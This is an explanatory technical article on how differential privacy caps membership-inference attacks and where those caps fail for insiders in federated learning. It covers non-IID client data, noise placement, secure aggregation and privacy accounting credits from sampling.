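# Limits of differential privacy against membership inference by insiders in federated learning with non-IID data

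## Federated learning, differential privacy and membership inference

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many parties. Each party keeps its own records and sends a central server only the results it computes from them. Because these results carry traces of individual records, an attacker can sometimes use them to tell whether a given person's record was in the training data, which is called membership inference. The main formal defence is differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single record can change a computation's output. This limit also caps the success of membership inference, but only under conditions that federated learning does not always meet.

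### One round of federated learning

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "federated learning" for a scheme in which mobile phones train a shared model. The same scheme works for hospitals. Suppose four hospitals with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 patient records want a model that predicts which patients will need to return within a month.

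A round begins when the server sends all four hospitals the current model, which is a long list of numbers called parameters. Each hospital trains the model on its own records, in one or more passes, which changes the parameters slightly. It then sends the server an update, which is either the new list or the change from the old one. The server averages the four lists, weighting each hospital by its share of the records, here 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If one parameter comes back as 0.50, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.70, its new value is 0.57. The server sends out the averaged model to start the next round, and the rounds continue until the model stops improving. McMahan and colleagues named this algorithm FederatedAveraging. In a simpler variant, each participant, or client, computes and sends a single gradient (the direction in which the parameters should move to reduce the model's error).

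Four hospitals form a cross-silo federation, which has a few clients, each an organisation with many people's records. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts the typical number of clients at 2 to 100. In a cross-device federation, such as the one behind Google's Gboard keyboard, the clients are phones or other devices. There may be up to ten billion of them, and the server typically picks between 50 and 5,000 for each of 500 to 10,000 rounds. This difference in scale matters for privacy because a phone will probably take part in a given training task only once, whereas a hospital can take part in every round. The same patient's record can then affect many updates.

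The clients' data also usually differ. For example, one hospital may treat mostly children and another mostly the elderly. McMahan and colleagues counted such "non-IID" data (a loose term for data that are not independent and identically distributed) among the defining features of federated learning.

Federated learning leaves records with the clients, but the model updates they send can still reveal private information. McMahan and colleagues pointed out that an update cannot contain more information than the records behind it, but it can contain a good deal. In their example, a model takes word counts as input, and the non-zero entries of its gradient reveal exactly which words a user has typed. According to the survey *The Federation Strikes Back* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024), other researchers had shown by 2018 that a server could reconstruct clients' data from their gradients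 with varying fidelity.

### Membership inference and why it can harm

Membership inference has a much narrower goal than reconstruction. The attacker already has a full record and wants to learn only whether it was in the model's training data.

Membership in the training data can itself be sensitive. Suppose the four hospitals train a model to choose drug doses and use only the records of patients with HIV. An insurer that has a patient's blood results and establishes that the patient was in the training data has learned the diagnosis, even if the blood results don't reveal it. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) used a similar example in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* to explain why membership matters. They then attacked models trained on hospital discharge data from Texas and judged membership correctly more than 70% of the time. They had only black-box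 access, meaning they could submit inputs and see the models' outputs but not look inside the models.

Most membership inference attacks exploit the fact that a model tends to do better on its training records than on new ones. Two designs recur in the literature.

In a loss-threshold attack, the attacker runs a record through the model and computes the loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the right answer. If the loss is below a threshold, such as the model's average training loss, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017) showed in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* that this attack needs only one query to the model.

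A shadow-model attack, introduced by Shokri and colleagues, takes more work. The attacker trains shadow models on similar data, knowing which records went into each, and then trains a classifier to tell members from non-members by the shadow models' outputs. The attacker then applies the classifier to the real model's output for the record in question to predict whether it was in the training data. The technique is still widely used, although *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) notes that it usually requires many shadow models and considerable computation.

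The loss-threshold attack needs much less computation than the shadow-model attack and is only somewhat less precise. Yeom and colleagues tested it on image classifiers and compared its precision (the share of "member" verdicts that are right) with the results Shokri and colleagues had reported for shadow models. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the loss threshold reached 0.874 and the shadow models more than 0.99. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that models learn with very little overfitting, the figures were 0.505 and 0.517, hardly better than random guessing. A model's vulnerability to such attacks depends heavily on how much better it performs on its training data than on new data.

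### Measuring an attack by its advantage

Precision is an awkward measure because it depends on the proportion of members among the records tested. Theorists prefer membership advantage, which Yeom and colleagues defined using a game. In the game, a model is trained on a set of records drawn at random from a population. Depending on a coin toss, the attacker then receives either a record from the training set or a fresh record from the same population, and must say which it is. The attacker knows the population and has access to the model. Because both kinds of record come from the same population, the record alone does not indicate whether it was in the training set, so any success beyond guessing must come from the model.

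The advantage is the attack's true-positive rate minus its false-positive rate. Suppose an attacker gives verdicts on 200 records, half of them members:

| | Verdict "member" | Verdict "non-member" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 members | 70 (hits) | 30 |
| 100 non-members | 40 (false alarms) | 60 |

The true-positive rate is 0.70 and the false-positive rate is 0.40, so the advantage is 0.30. An attacker who always answers "member" has true-positive and false-positive rates of 1, and therefore an advantage of 0. Perfect verdicts give an advantage of 1. When the two groups are equally large, the advantage is also twice the accuracy minus one. Here 130 of the 200 verdicts are right, so the accuracy is 0.65 and the advantage is 2 × 0.65 − 1 = 0.30.

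In their image experiments, Yeom and colleagues used equal numbers of members and non-members, and their attack correctly identified over 99% of the members. By the same arithmetic, its precision figures correspond to an advantage of about 0.85 on CIFAR-100 and 0.02 on MNIST.

Advantage is an average, so it can hide a complete loss of privacy for some members. An attacker who identifies 30 of the 100 members with no false positives leaves those 30 people with no privacy, but has the same advantage, 0.30, as the attacker in the table above, whose "member" verdicts all remain open to doubt.

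### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can achieve, whichever method the attacker uses. It compares two runs of the same randomised computation M, one on a dataset D and the other on a neighbouring dataset D′ that differs from D in one record. The computation is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

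The inequality means that anything an observer looks for in the output is almost as likely to appear with the record as without it. The parameter ε sets the factor by which the two probabilities may differ, which is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and 22,000 at ε = 10. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023) reports that work on deep learning commonly accepts values of ε up to 10, where the inequality alone rules out very little.

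An old survey technique shows how randomness provides this protection, and *Overview and Fundamental Techniques* (Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani, 2025) uses it to introduce the subject. A respondent who is asked an embarrassing yes-or-no question tosses a coin in private. On tails she answers truthfully. On heads she tosses again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. She therefore says "yes" with probability 3/4 if the truth is "yes" and 1/4 if it is "no". The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1, and δ is 0. An observer who takes every answer at face value has a hit rate of 0.75 and a false-alarm rate of 0.25. The difference of 0.5 is the observer's advantage at guessing the truth, and no other way of interpreting the answer gives a larger one.

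The parameter δ allows for rare failures. In the worst case that Ponomareva and colleagues describe, each record has a probability δ of triggering an output that occurs only when the record is present, which reveals its presence. An attacker would then identify δn of n records on average, so they recommend a δ far smaller than 1/n. With the four hospitals' 10,000 records and δ = 10⁻⁵, the attacker would identify an average of 0.1 records.

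"Neighbouring" has two definitions. Under add-or-remove, D′ is D with one record added or removed. Under replace-one, D′ is D with one record replaced by another. A replacement is equivalent to a removal followed by an addition, so for the same ε a replace-one guarantee is roughly twice as strong, and published values of ε are hard to compare without knowing which definition was used for each. A "record" can be a single row in a table, everything one person contributed, or a client's whole dataset. This choice, called the unit of privacy, determines whom the guarantee protects.

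Because differential privacy compares D with D′, it also does not cover harm that a person would suffer even if their data were left out. Fioretto and colleagues imagine a smoker who joins a medical study in the 1950s. The study finds that smoking causes lung cancer, and his insurer raises his premium. The finding harms him, but the study would have reached it without him, so by the standard of differential privacy it has not violated his privacy.

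Two properties make the definition practical for training over many rounds. The first is immunity to post-processing, which means that no computation on a private output can weaken the guarantee unless it uses the original data again. If a hospital adds enough noise to its update before sending it, the hospital's ε also applies to the server's average, the final model and the result of any attack on that model. The guarantee does not protect against an attacker who sees the update before the noise is added.

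Differential privacy also composes. If someone sees the outputs of several private computations on the same data, the combined guarantee has an ε no greater than the sum of the separate ones, and likewise for δ. A hundred rounds at ε = 0.1 each therefore give a total ε of at most 10. This bound covers an observer who kept every round's output, as an attacker inside a federation may well have done. If hospitals hold separate records, the guarantee for their combined outputs is that of the weakest hospital, and their ε values are not added. But if a patient has a record at two of the hospitals, the guarantee for that patient must account for both.

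### DP-SGD

The standard way to train a neural network under differential privacy is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, considered adding noise only once, to the finished model. The trouble is that nobody has a tight estimate of how far one record can move the final parameters of a neural network, and noise sized for the worst case would ruin the model. They put the noise into every training step instead. After drawing a random sample of records, the algorithm does the following:

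1. **Clip.** It computes the gradient for each record separately and scales down any that is longer than a fixed length C. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), whose length is 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4) stays as it is.
2. **Sum.** It adds up the clipped gradients. Adding or removing one record can now shift the sum by no more than C, and replacing one can shift it by no more than 2C.
3. **Add noise.** It adds a random Gaussian number with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
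4. **Update.** It divides by the expected sample size and moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite to the result.

Clipping ensures that one record contributes at most 1/σ times the noise's standard deviation to a training step, where σ is the noise multiplier. Without clipping, a single unusual patient could produce a gradient large enough to stand out above whatever noise the designers had chosen.

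Training takes thousands of such steps, and adding up their ε values would greatly overstate the total. Abadi and colleagues devised the moments accountant, which gives a tighter bound by tracking the distribution of the privacy loss over the whole run. In their example, each step samples 1% of the data, σ is 4 and δ is 10⁻⁵. After 10,000 steps, the best general composition theorem of the time gave ε ≈ 9.34, and the moments accountant gave ε ≈ 1.26. The training run was the same in both cases and only the proof differed, so a published ε is an upper bound on the leakage and may be loose.

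The guarantee is meant to hold even against a strong attacker. Abadi and colleagues allowed for one who knows the training procedure, can read the model's parameters and controls some or even all of the other training records. This attacker is much more like a dishonest participant in a federation than an outsider who queries the finished model.

### The conditions behind the cap

Yeom and colleagues proved that when training satisfies ε-differential privacy, no attacker in their game can have an advantage above a limit that depends only on ε. The proof covers attackers in that game, so the four hospitals cannot simply choose ε, look up the limit, and tell patients that no attacker can do better.

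In the game, however, the attacker receives only one trained model. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* that the likely attackers in a federation are insiders, either the server or another client, who can watch the model change from round to round. The server may also see each hospital's individual update. Whether the stated ε applies to everything these insiders see depends on where the noise is added and what the privacy accounting includes.

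The game also draws every record independently from a single population, but real patient records are not all independent or from the same population. Two sisters may share a hereditary disease and attend different hospitals, so a model trained on one sister's record may also react to the other's. If one hospital treats children and another treats the elderly, an attacker may guess from a record's age field which of them trained on it, without looking at any model.

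These difficulties raise two separate questions. The first is whether the guarantee covers everything the insider sees, which depends on how the system is designed and how its noise is accounted for. The second is whether an insider can infer a person's membership from other people's records. If so, the insider's advantage may exceed the cap even when ε is correct and covers every message.

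## The caps on advantage that differential privacy gives

Researchers have proved three successively tighter caps on membership advantage, each a function of ε alone or of ε and δ. The proofs concern two games that differ in how much the attacker knows.

### Two membership games

Game 1 is the game of Yeom and colleagues described earlier, here with its exact rules:

1. The data owner draws n records independently from a population and trains a model on them.
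2. The owner tosses a fair coin. On heads, the owner picks one of the n training records at random. On tails, the owner draws a fresh record from the same population.
3. The attacker receives this record and the trained model, and answers "member" or "non-member". The attacker also knows n, the training algorithm and how common each kind of record is in the population.

The fresh record comes from the whole population, so it may also be a training record. If the owner excluded training records when drawing non-members, an attacker could beat chance without the model by answering "member" for common records and "non-member" for rare ones. Because the owner includes them, even a perfect attacker's advantage is slightly below 1. If 10,000 training records came from a population of 100,000 equally likely ones, about 9.5% of fresh draws would also be in the training set, and the highest possible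 advantage would be about 0.905. In a large population, the overlap is negligible.

Game 2 gives the attacker far more knowledge. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, call it the strong-adversary experiment:

1. The owner holds n − 1 records, and there are two candidates, z and z′, for the last place. The attacker knows all of these records.
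2. The owner tosses a fair coin and trains a model on the n − 1 records plus z (heads) or plus z′ (tails).
3. The attacker receives the model and says which candidate the owner used.

In the two-candidate game, the advantage is the probability that the attacker answers "z" when the owner used z, minus the probability of the same answer when the owner used z′. This game matches the replace-one definition of neighbouring datasets. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) uses a variant that matches the add-or-remove definition, in which the owner trains with or without a single candidate.

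In the four-hospital federation, the attacker in Game 2 would know 9,999 of the 10,000 patient records. Even if the three largest hospitals pooled their data to attack the smallest, they would know only 9,000. Humphries and colleagues consider the Game 2 attacker unrealistically strong. They also object that the coin determines which model the owner trains, whereas in practice an owner trains once and each record's membership is then fixed. However, a cap on this attacker's advantage also applies to any attacker who knows less. And because the n − 1 records can be anything, a cap for Game 2 holds even if a dishonest client chose some of them to make its attack easier.

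### From the definition to three formulas

Take the set of models to which an attacker responds "member". Differential privacy with δ = 0 requires the probability of this set with the record to be at most e^ε times its probability without the record, so TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR, where TPR and FPR are the attack's true-positive and false-positive rates. Subtracting FPR from both sides gives an advantage of at most (e^ε − 1) · FPR. Since FPR cannot exceed 1, the advantage is at most

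e^ε − 1,

which is the cap that Yeom and colleagues proved. *Privacy in Practice* (2022) extends it to (ε, δ)-differential privacy by adding δ. The last step is wasteful, because an attack with a false-positive rate of 1 has no advantage at all. As a result the formula exceeds 1, the most any attacker could achieve anyway, once ε passes ln 2, or about 0.69.

Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, got more out of the same inequality. With δ included it reads TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ, so the false-positive rate is at least e^(−ε)(TPR − δ). Subtracting this minimum from TPR leaves an advantage of at most (1 − e^(−ε)) · TPR + δe^(−ε). The expression is largest when TPR is 1, which gives the second cap:

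1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ).

This value is below 1 whenever δ is, but no attack can reach it. To reach it at ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attacker would have to recognise every member while wrongly flagging only 37% of non-members. The attacker would then answer "non-member" with probability 0.63 when the record was absent and never when it was present. Differential privacy rules this out because it limits the ratio of probabilities for every set of outputs, including those that lead to "non-member".

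The third cap uses both limits. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, proved that a mechanism is (ε, δ)-differentially private exactly when every possible test on every pair of neighbouring datasets satisfies

(1 − TPR) + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ and

FPR + e^ε · (1 − TPR) ≥ 1 − δ.

The first inequality is the one Erlingsson and colleagues used, rearranged. The second comes from applying the definition to the "non-member" outputs. Humphries and colleagues added the two:

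(1 + e^ε)(1 − TPR + FPR) ≥ 2(1 − δ).

The second bracket is 1 minus the advantage. Dividing by 1 + e^ε and rearranging gives

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

The third cap cannot be lowered in general, because the survey respondent who tosses coins before answering reaches it. Her ε is ln 3 and her δ is 0, so the cap is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5, which is exactly the advantage an observer has at guessing her true answer. The first two formulas give 2 and 0.67. Suitably weighted coins reach the third cap at any other ε. Proving a smaller cap therefore requires knowing more about a mechanism than its ε. For Gaussian noise, for example, a direct calculation gives a smaller maximum.

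### What the caps amount to

The table gives the three caps for δ = 10⁻⁵. The last column converts the third cap into the maximum attack accuracy, (e^ε + δ)/(e^ε + 1), when members and non-members are equally common.

| ε | e^ε − 1 | 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ) | (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1) | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 0.525 |
| 1 | 1.718 | 0.632 | 0.462 | 0.731 |
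| 2.2 | 8.025 | 0.889 | 0.800 | 0.900 |
| 10 | 22,025 | 0.99995 | 0.99991 | 0.99995 |

At ε = 0.1 all three caps are useful, and the third is about half the size of the others. By ε = 1 the first is already meaningless. The other two weaken gradually. The second passes 0.9 at ε ≈ 2.3 and 0.99 at ε ≈ 4.6, while the third passes the same levels at ε ≈ 2.9 and ε ≈ 5.3. At ε = 10, the upper end of what deep-learning practitioners commonly accept, none of the three rules out a nearly perfect attack.

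The cap on advantage is lower than these figures for an attacker who wants few false positives. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) bounds the advantage separately for each false-positive rate. At ε = 1, only an attack that recognises 73% of members and wrongly flags 27% of non-members can reach the cap of 0.462. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the inequality TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ limits the true-positive rate to about 2.7%. With no false positives, the limit is δ. An attacker therefore cannot identify 30 of 100 members without ever flagging a non-member, even at values of ε that permit an average advantage of 0.30.

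The formulas also give a lower bound on ε from an attack's advantage. If an attack has an advantage of 0.30 within the rules of either game, the second cap implies that ε is at least ln(1/0.7), or 0.36, and the third that it is at least ln(1.3/0.7), or 0.62 (ignoring δ). A hospital that had advertised ε = 0.5 would therefore have a fault in its code or its accounting, which only the third cap would reveal.

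### What the proofs take for granted

The proofs rest on three premises, of which the last concerns only Game 1:

1. **The attacker sees nothing but the output of the private mechanism.** An ε computed for the finished model, for example, implies no cap on what a server can learn from updates that hospitals send without noise.
2. **The two training sets differ in one record.** If one patient contributed three records, the guarantee for all three together has parameter 3ε. At ε = 1 the third cap for that patient is then 0.91 instead of 0.46. The definition of neighbouring must also fit the game. An ε of 1 under add-or-remove can correspond to 2 under replace-one, which raises the third cap in the two-candidate game to 0.76.
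3. **The records are independent, and non-members come from the same distribution as members.** Game 2 needs no such premise, because its records are fixed in advance and only the coin and the training algorithm are random.

The way Humphries and colleagues carried their cap over from Game 2 shows why Game 1 needs the third premise. Suppose the owner in Game 1 always picks a training record z and draws a fresh record z′, and uses the coin only to choose which of them to show. This doesn't change the attacker's position. Now let the attacker also see the other record and the remaining n − 1 training records. This extra information cannot reduce the best attacker's advantage.

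Both z and z′ are drawn from the same population, independently of each other and of the other n − 1 records. Exchanging their roles therefore changes no probabilities, so showing the attacker the fresh record is equivalent to training on the other candidate in Game 2. The advantage in Game 1 is then at most an average of advantages in Game 2, each of which is within the cap. Yeom and colleagues make a similar exchange in their proof. The exchange is not valid if training records depend on one another, as in another game that Humphries and colleagues define.

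Erlingsson and colleagues illustrate the other half of the premise with images. If every training image starts with a pixel of value 0 and every test image with a pixel of value 1, an attacker who checks that pixel has an advantage of 1. The attacker doesn't need the model, so no amount of noise in training can reduce this advantage.

Yeom and colleagues' cap applies even to an attacker who reads the model's parameters, although their own attacks only query the model. In Game 1 the owner hands over the model itself, and the proof does not depend on how the attacker uses it. Kulynych, Yaghini and colleagues (2022) made this explicit in *Disparate Vulnerability to Membership Inference Attacks*. Their attacker can compute any features of the model and the record, including gradients, and the cap e^ε − 1 holds for every choice of features. It also holds within each subgroup of the population,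 so the attacker's advantage against a minority cannot exceed the cap even when the average advantage is low.

The gradients in that result are ones the attacker computes from the finished model, not the updates that clients send during training.

### From ε to a particular attacker's risk

Both games start with a fair coin, whereas a real attacker may have good reason to think membership likely or unlikely. Kazan, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk*, calculate how far such a belief can move. If the attacker starts with probability p that the target is in the data and the mechanism is ε-differentially private, then after seeing the output the attacker's probability is at most

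p/(p + (1 − p)e^(−ε))

and at least p/(p + (1 − p)e^ε). At ε = 1, an insurer who thinks there is a 1% chance that a customer's record was in the HIV training set can end up at 2.7% at most. One who starts at 50% can reach 73%, the accuracy in the table, and one who starts at 90% can reach 96%.

The attacker's estimate of the probability that a record is a member can rise by the most percentage points when it starts at p = 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). At ε = 1, that is a rise from 38% to 62%. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) also finds that the starting probability with the largest possible gain varies with ε, while the limit on the attacker's accuracy rises with the starting probability. The usual starting probability of 50% is therefore a convention and not always the worst case.

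These limits are certain only when δ = 0. For positive δ, Kazan and colleagues choose a failure rate δ′ larger than δ and replace ε with ln((δ′e^ε + δ)/(δ′ − δ)). The limits then hold with probability at least 1 − δ′. Without this change, they do not necessarily hold with probability 1 − δ. With δ = 10⁻⁵ and δ′ = 0.05, the change in ε is negligible. In their example, a company whose services 10% of people use reports ε = 1.8. An attacker who knows only that 10% figure can become at most 40% sure that a target is a customer, and one who starts at 50% can become at most 86% sure. Each limit holds with 95% probability.

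They also apply the method to repeated releases, which resemble the rounds of a federation. Each release has ε = 0.05, and the attacker starts with a 50% probability of membership. If the analyst adds up the ε values, the limit on the attacker's final probability passes 80% after 28 releases. With the optimal composition theorem of Kairouz and colleagues, the limit passes 80% after 96 releases.

*A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* (Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues, 2025) also covers attackers who have many targets or want to recover a secret instead of testing membership. Its limits start from the attacker's chance of success on each target without the mechanism's output. For a single target and δ = 0, the limit has the same formula as the upper limit of Kazan and colleagues, with p as that baseline chance. For several targets, the attacker's number of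 successes is no better than the number of heads in independent coin tosses, each weighted to the limit for its target. At ε = 1, an attacker who tests the membership of 100 people at even odds can expect at most 73 right answers, compared with 50 from guessing.

The ε needed to prevent reconstruction depends heavily on the baseline. Swanberg and colleagues asked how small ε must be to keep an attacker's advantage at recovering a secret below 0.05. Here advantage means the gain over the baseline as a fraction of the largest possible gain. For a random nine-digit number, ε = 17.8 is enough. Names in a collection of emails require 2.37, and nine-digit passwords require 0.25 because many people choose the same few. An ε too large to protect against membership inference can therefore still protect an unpredictable record well against reconstruction.

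*Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) tightens such limits by using a mechanism's full curve of attainable true-positive and false-positive rates instead of a single pair of ε and δ. For the state-level data of the 2020 US census, with ε = 10.6 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰, the standard formula allows an attacker's success at inferring an attribute to rise by more than 99 percentage points. Using the full curve lowers this maximum to 52 percentage points for the same released data.

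The three analyses differ in what they assume the attacker knows beforehand. Kazan and colleagues assume the attacker knows all of everyone else's records and the target's attributes, and is unsure only whether the target is present. Kulynych, Gomez and their co-authors also assume the attacker knows every record but one, but leave the contents of that record uncertain. Swanberg and colleagues allow several unknown records and any prior beliefs about each, provided the records are independent of one another. The attacker may know, and even choose, the remaining records.

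The difference matters for the two sisters with a hereditary disease. An attacker who already knows one sister's record can use it to set p for the other, and the limit of Kazan and colleagues then applies only to what the model adds to that knowledge. If the attacker knows neither record, the sisters are dependent targets, and the bound of Swanberg and colleagues does not apply.

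## What an insider sees and whether the guarantee covers it

Bai and colleagues doubt that the caps on membership advantage carry over to federated learning. They write in their survey that the first two caps, e^ε − 1 and 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ), rest on the restrictive assumptions that the attacker has only black-box access to the model and that members and non-members are independent draws from the same distribution. They object that insiders in a federation have white-box access and that the clients' data differ. The objection about the data is sound, but the one about access is mostly mistaken. There is, however, a real and related danger that an insider sees something the privacy accounting left out.

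### Why the caps do not need black-box access

Yeom and colleagues proved the first cap for an attacker who receives the model, including its parameters. The survey's description fits the attacks they ran but not their proof.

Seeing noisy gradients does not let an insider exceed the cap either, provided the guarantee covers them. DP-SGD adds noise at every training step, and the usual accounting treats the result of every step as public. The guarantee therefore holds against an attacker who sees every intermediate model and may also know the starting parameters and all the records except the target, as Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024) describe in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), theorists assume this much access because they do not know how to prove the guarantee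 otherwise. A hospital in a federation faces such an attacker because the other participants receive a new model in every round, whereas a company that trains a model in its own data centre and releases only the result does not.

A cap from differential privacy holds for an attacker who sees only outputs that the guarantee covers and anything computed from them. It fails if the attacker also sees an update without its noise, the noise itself, or a random choice that the accounting assumed to be secret. Because the type of access doesn't determine whether the cap holds, Bai and colleagues' remark about black-box access is too strict, and their statement elsewhere in the survey that differential privacy protects against attacks "from all sides" is too generous.

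Papers also use "white-box" in different senses. For Bai and colleagues, white-box access means seeing a model's parameters and internal computations. In *Beyond Membership* (2025), it means seeing the intermediate models during training. *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2018), which introduced the idea of "insider membership inference" in federated learning, uses "white-box knowledge" to mean access to part of the training data or a noisy copy of it. Saying that a cap "assumes a black-box attacker" therefore tells the reader little without a list of the outputs that the guarantee covers.

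### Who sees what, and who adds the noise

Zhao and colleagues point out that the server can watch each client's updates over time and controls which global model the clients see. A fellow client sees the global model in each round it joins but controls only its own upload.

Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the updates. *SoK* (Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann, 2026), a survey of systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy, describes a common version in which each pair of clients agrees on a secret random number. One client adds the number to its update and the other subtracts it. If two hospitals have the values 0.50 and 0.60 and agree on 37, they send 37.50 and −36.40. The server adds these and gets 1.10, the correct sum, without learning either value. Real systems use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so a masked value looks completely random.

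Secure aggregation alone gives no differential privacy, because the sum contains no noise. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025) presents an attack in which a malicious server alters the model's parameters and then recovers clients' records exactly from their gradients. With secure aggregation and enough rounds, the server could still recover the records, though it could not always tell which client each one came from.

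There are three ways to add the noise. With central noise, the server adds it to the combined update. With local noise, each client adds enough to protect its own update without relying on anyone else. With distributed noise, each client adds a small share, and only the sum of the shares reaches the planned amount.

How the noise is added has a large effect on accuracy. If the guarantee requires noise of variance σ² in the sum, a trusted server adds exactly that amount. If each of n clients instead adds noise of variance σ² to its own update, the noise in the sum has variance nσ², so with 100 clients its standard deviation is ten times as large as necessary. Heikkilä, Lagerspetz and colleagues (2017), in *Differentially Private Bayesian Learning on Distributed Data*, avoid this excess by having each client add only a share of the noise and combining the results with a secure summation protocol.

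The table shows whether the stated ε applies to each attacker, assuming that everyone follows the protocol, nobody colludes, and the calculation of ε counts every round and does not rely on keeping anything secret from the attacker.

| Attacker | The server adds the noise | The clients add it in shares | Each client adds it in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server that sees each update | No: the updates arrive without noise | No: each update carries only one share | Yes |
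| Server behind secure aggregation | No, if it sees the sum before adding noise; yes, if another party adds secret noise first | Yes, if enough honest clients take part | Yes |
| Fellow client | Yes | Not quite: the client can subtract its own share, unless the others add extra | Yes |
| User of the final model | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Differential privacy protects against all four attackers only if each client adds the full amount of noise itself. In federations of hospitals, "local differential privacy" often means that each hospital runs DP-SGD on its own records. The stated ε then usually applies to a single record, not to the hospital's whole dataset.

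### Messages that carry too little noise

When the server adds the noise, it sees the updates before the noise is added. Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy*, note that central noise requires a server that everyone trusts. Encrypting the updates in transit would not help, since the server decrypts them.

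Secure aggregation changes little if the server obtains the exact sum before adding the noise. Capano and colleagues describe two ways to avoid this. A separate, partly trusted server can supply the noise, as long as it has access to either the noise or the noisy result, but not both. Alternatively, several servers can generate the noise jointly under encryption, so that none of them can read it. In their tests, drawing Gaussian noise this way took about a thousand times as long as on one machine and made federated training nearly ten times slower.

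Distributed noise is also too weak against a server that sees each update separately. If 100 clients each add a hundredth of the planned variance, the noise in each update has only a tenth of the planned standard deviation. Secure aggregation addresses this by revealing only the sum to the server. The guarantee then also depends on the encryption, so it holds only against attackers with limited computing power, and δ must include the small probability that the encryption fails.

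Clients may send other information that the noise does not cover. In FederatedAveraging, the server weights each hospital by its number of records. An insider who knows 999 of a hospital's records and learns that it reported 1,000 can tell that one more patient took part. Noise in the model update does not hide this, so an add-or-remove guarantee must also cover the count. Under replace-one, the count is the same in both datasets and reveals nothing. Heikkilä and colleagues faced a similar problem when their method needed the standard deviations of the clients' data. They estimated these with an extra private summation, which they counted against the privacy budget.

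An insider who keeps the results of every round also faces a much weaker cap than the single-round ε suggests. At ε = 0.1 per round, the cap for one round is 0.05. Adding the ε of each round, as *Scalable and Private Federated Learning Using Distributed Differential Privacy and Secure Aggregation* (2026) does, gives ε = 5 and a cap of 0.99 for 50 rounds.

### Credit for a secret sample

Many training procedures use only a random sample of the data in each round, and the accounting gives them credit for it. Suppose a computation is (ε, δ)-differentially private and runs on a sample that includes each record with probability q. For an observer who does not know which records are in the sample, the parameters fall to

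ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and qδ.

With q = 0.01 and ε = 1, the credited ε is ln(1.0172), or about 0.017, and the third cap is about 0.009. These values are low because the record plays no part in 99 rounds out of 100, which leaves nothing about it to detect in those rounds. But if an attacker knows that the record was in this round's sample, the original ε of 1 applies and the cap is 0.46, more than fifty times as high. *Federated Learning with Enhanced Privacy via Model Splitting and Random Client Participation* (2025) uses a simpler bound for a client that samples its own records, (2qε, qδ) for ε up to 1. It gives 0.02 here and also depends on keeping the sample secret from the attacker.

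Cebere and colleagues stress that the credit for random sampling depends on keeping the random choice secret. The ε of 1.26 that Abadi and colleagues calculated for 10,000 training steps includes this credit, so it would not hold against someone who knew which records each step used. A hospital that samples its own patients can keep the choice secret, which makes the credit valid against the server and the other hospitals. If the server chooses which phones take part in a round, the credit for that choice is not valid against the server.

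Information is easier to hide from fellow clients. *Federated f-Differential Privacy* (2021) analyses what they can learn and tightens a client's privacy guarantee to account for rounds in which the client was not selected and so sent nothing. The resulting guarantee is the same against every other client.

An attacker who isn't told which clients were selected may still be able to work it out. Hasırcıoğlu and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Amplification via Random Participation in Federated Learning*, analyse schemes that first select clients at random and then select records within each client. A client's records can be sampled only if that client is selected, so their selection is correlated. If each client holds few records, the guarantee is close to that for sampling from one central dataset. If each holds many, the output may reveal with high confidence which clients took part. Hasırcıoğlu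 and Gündüz allow for this in their accounting instead of simply multiplying the two sampling rates, which would overstate the privacy guarantee. Random participation still improves on sampling records alone.

### Credit for shuffling

In the shuffle model, each client adds noise to its message, and a trusted intermediary mixes the messages before the server sees them. The server cannot link a message to its sender, so the calculated ε is smaller than the clients' own noise would give. *Shuffled Model of Federated Learning* (2020) combines this reduction in ε with the reductions from sampling clients and records.

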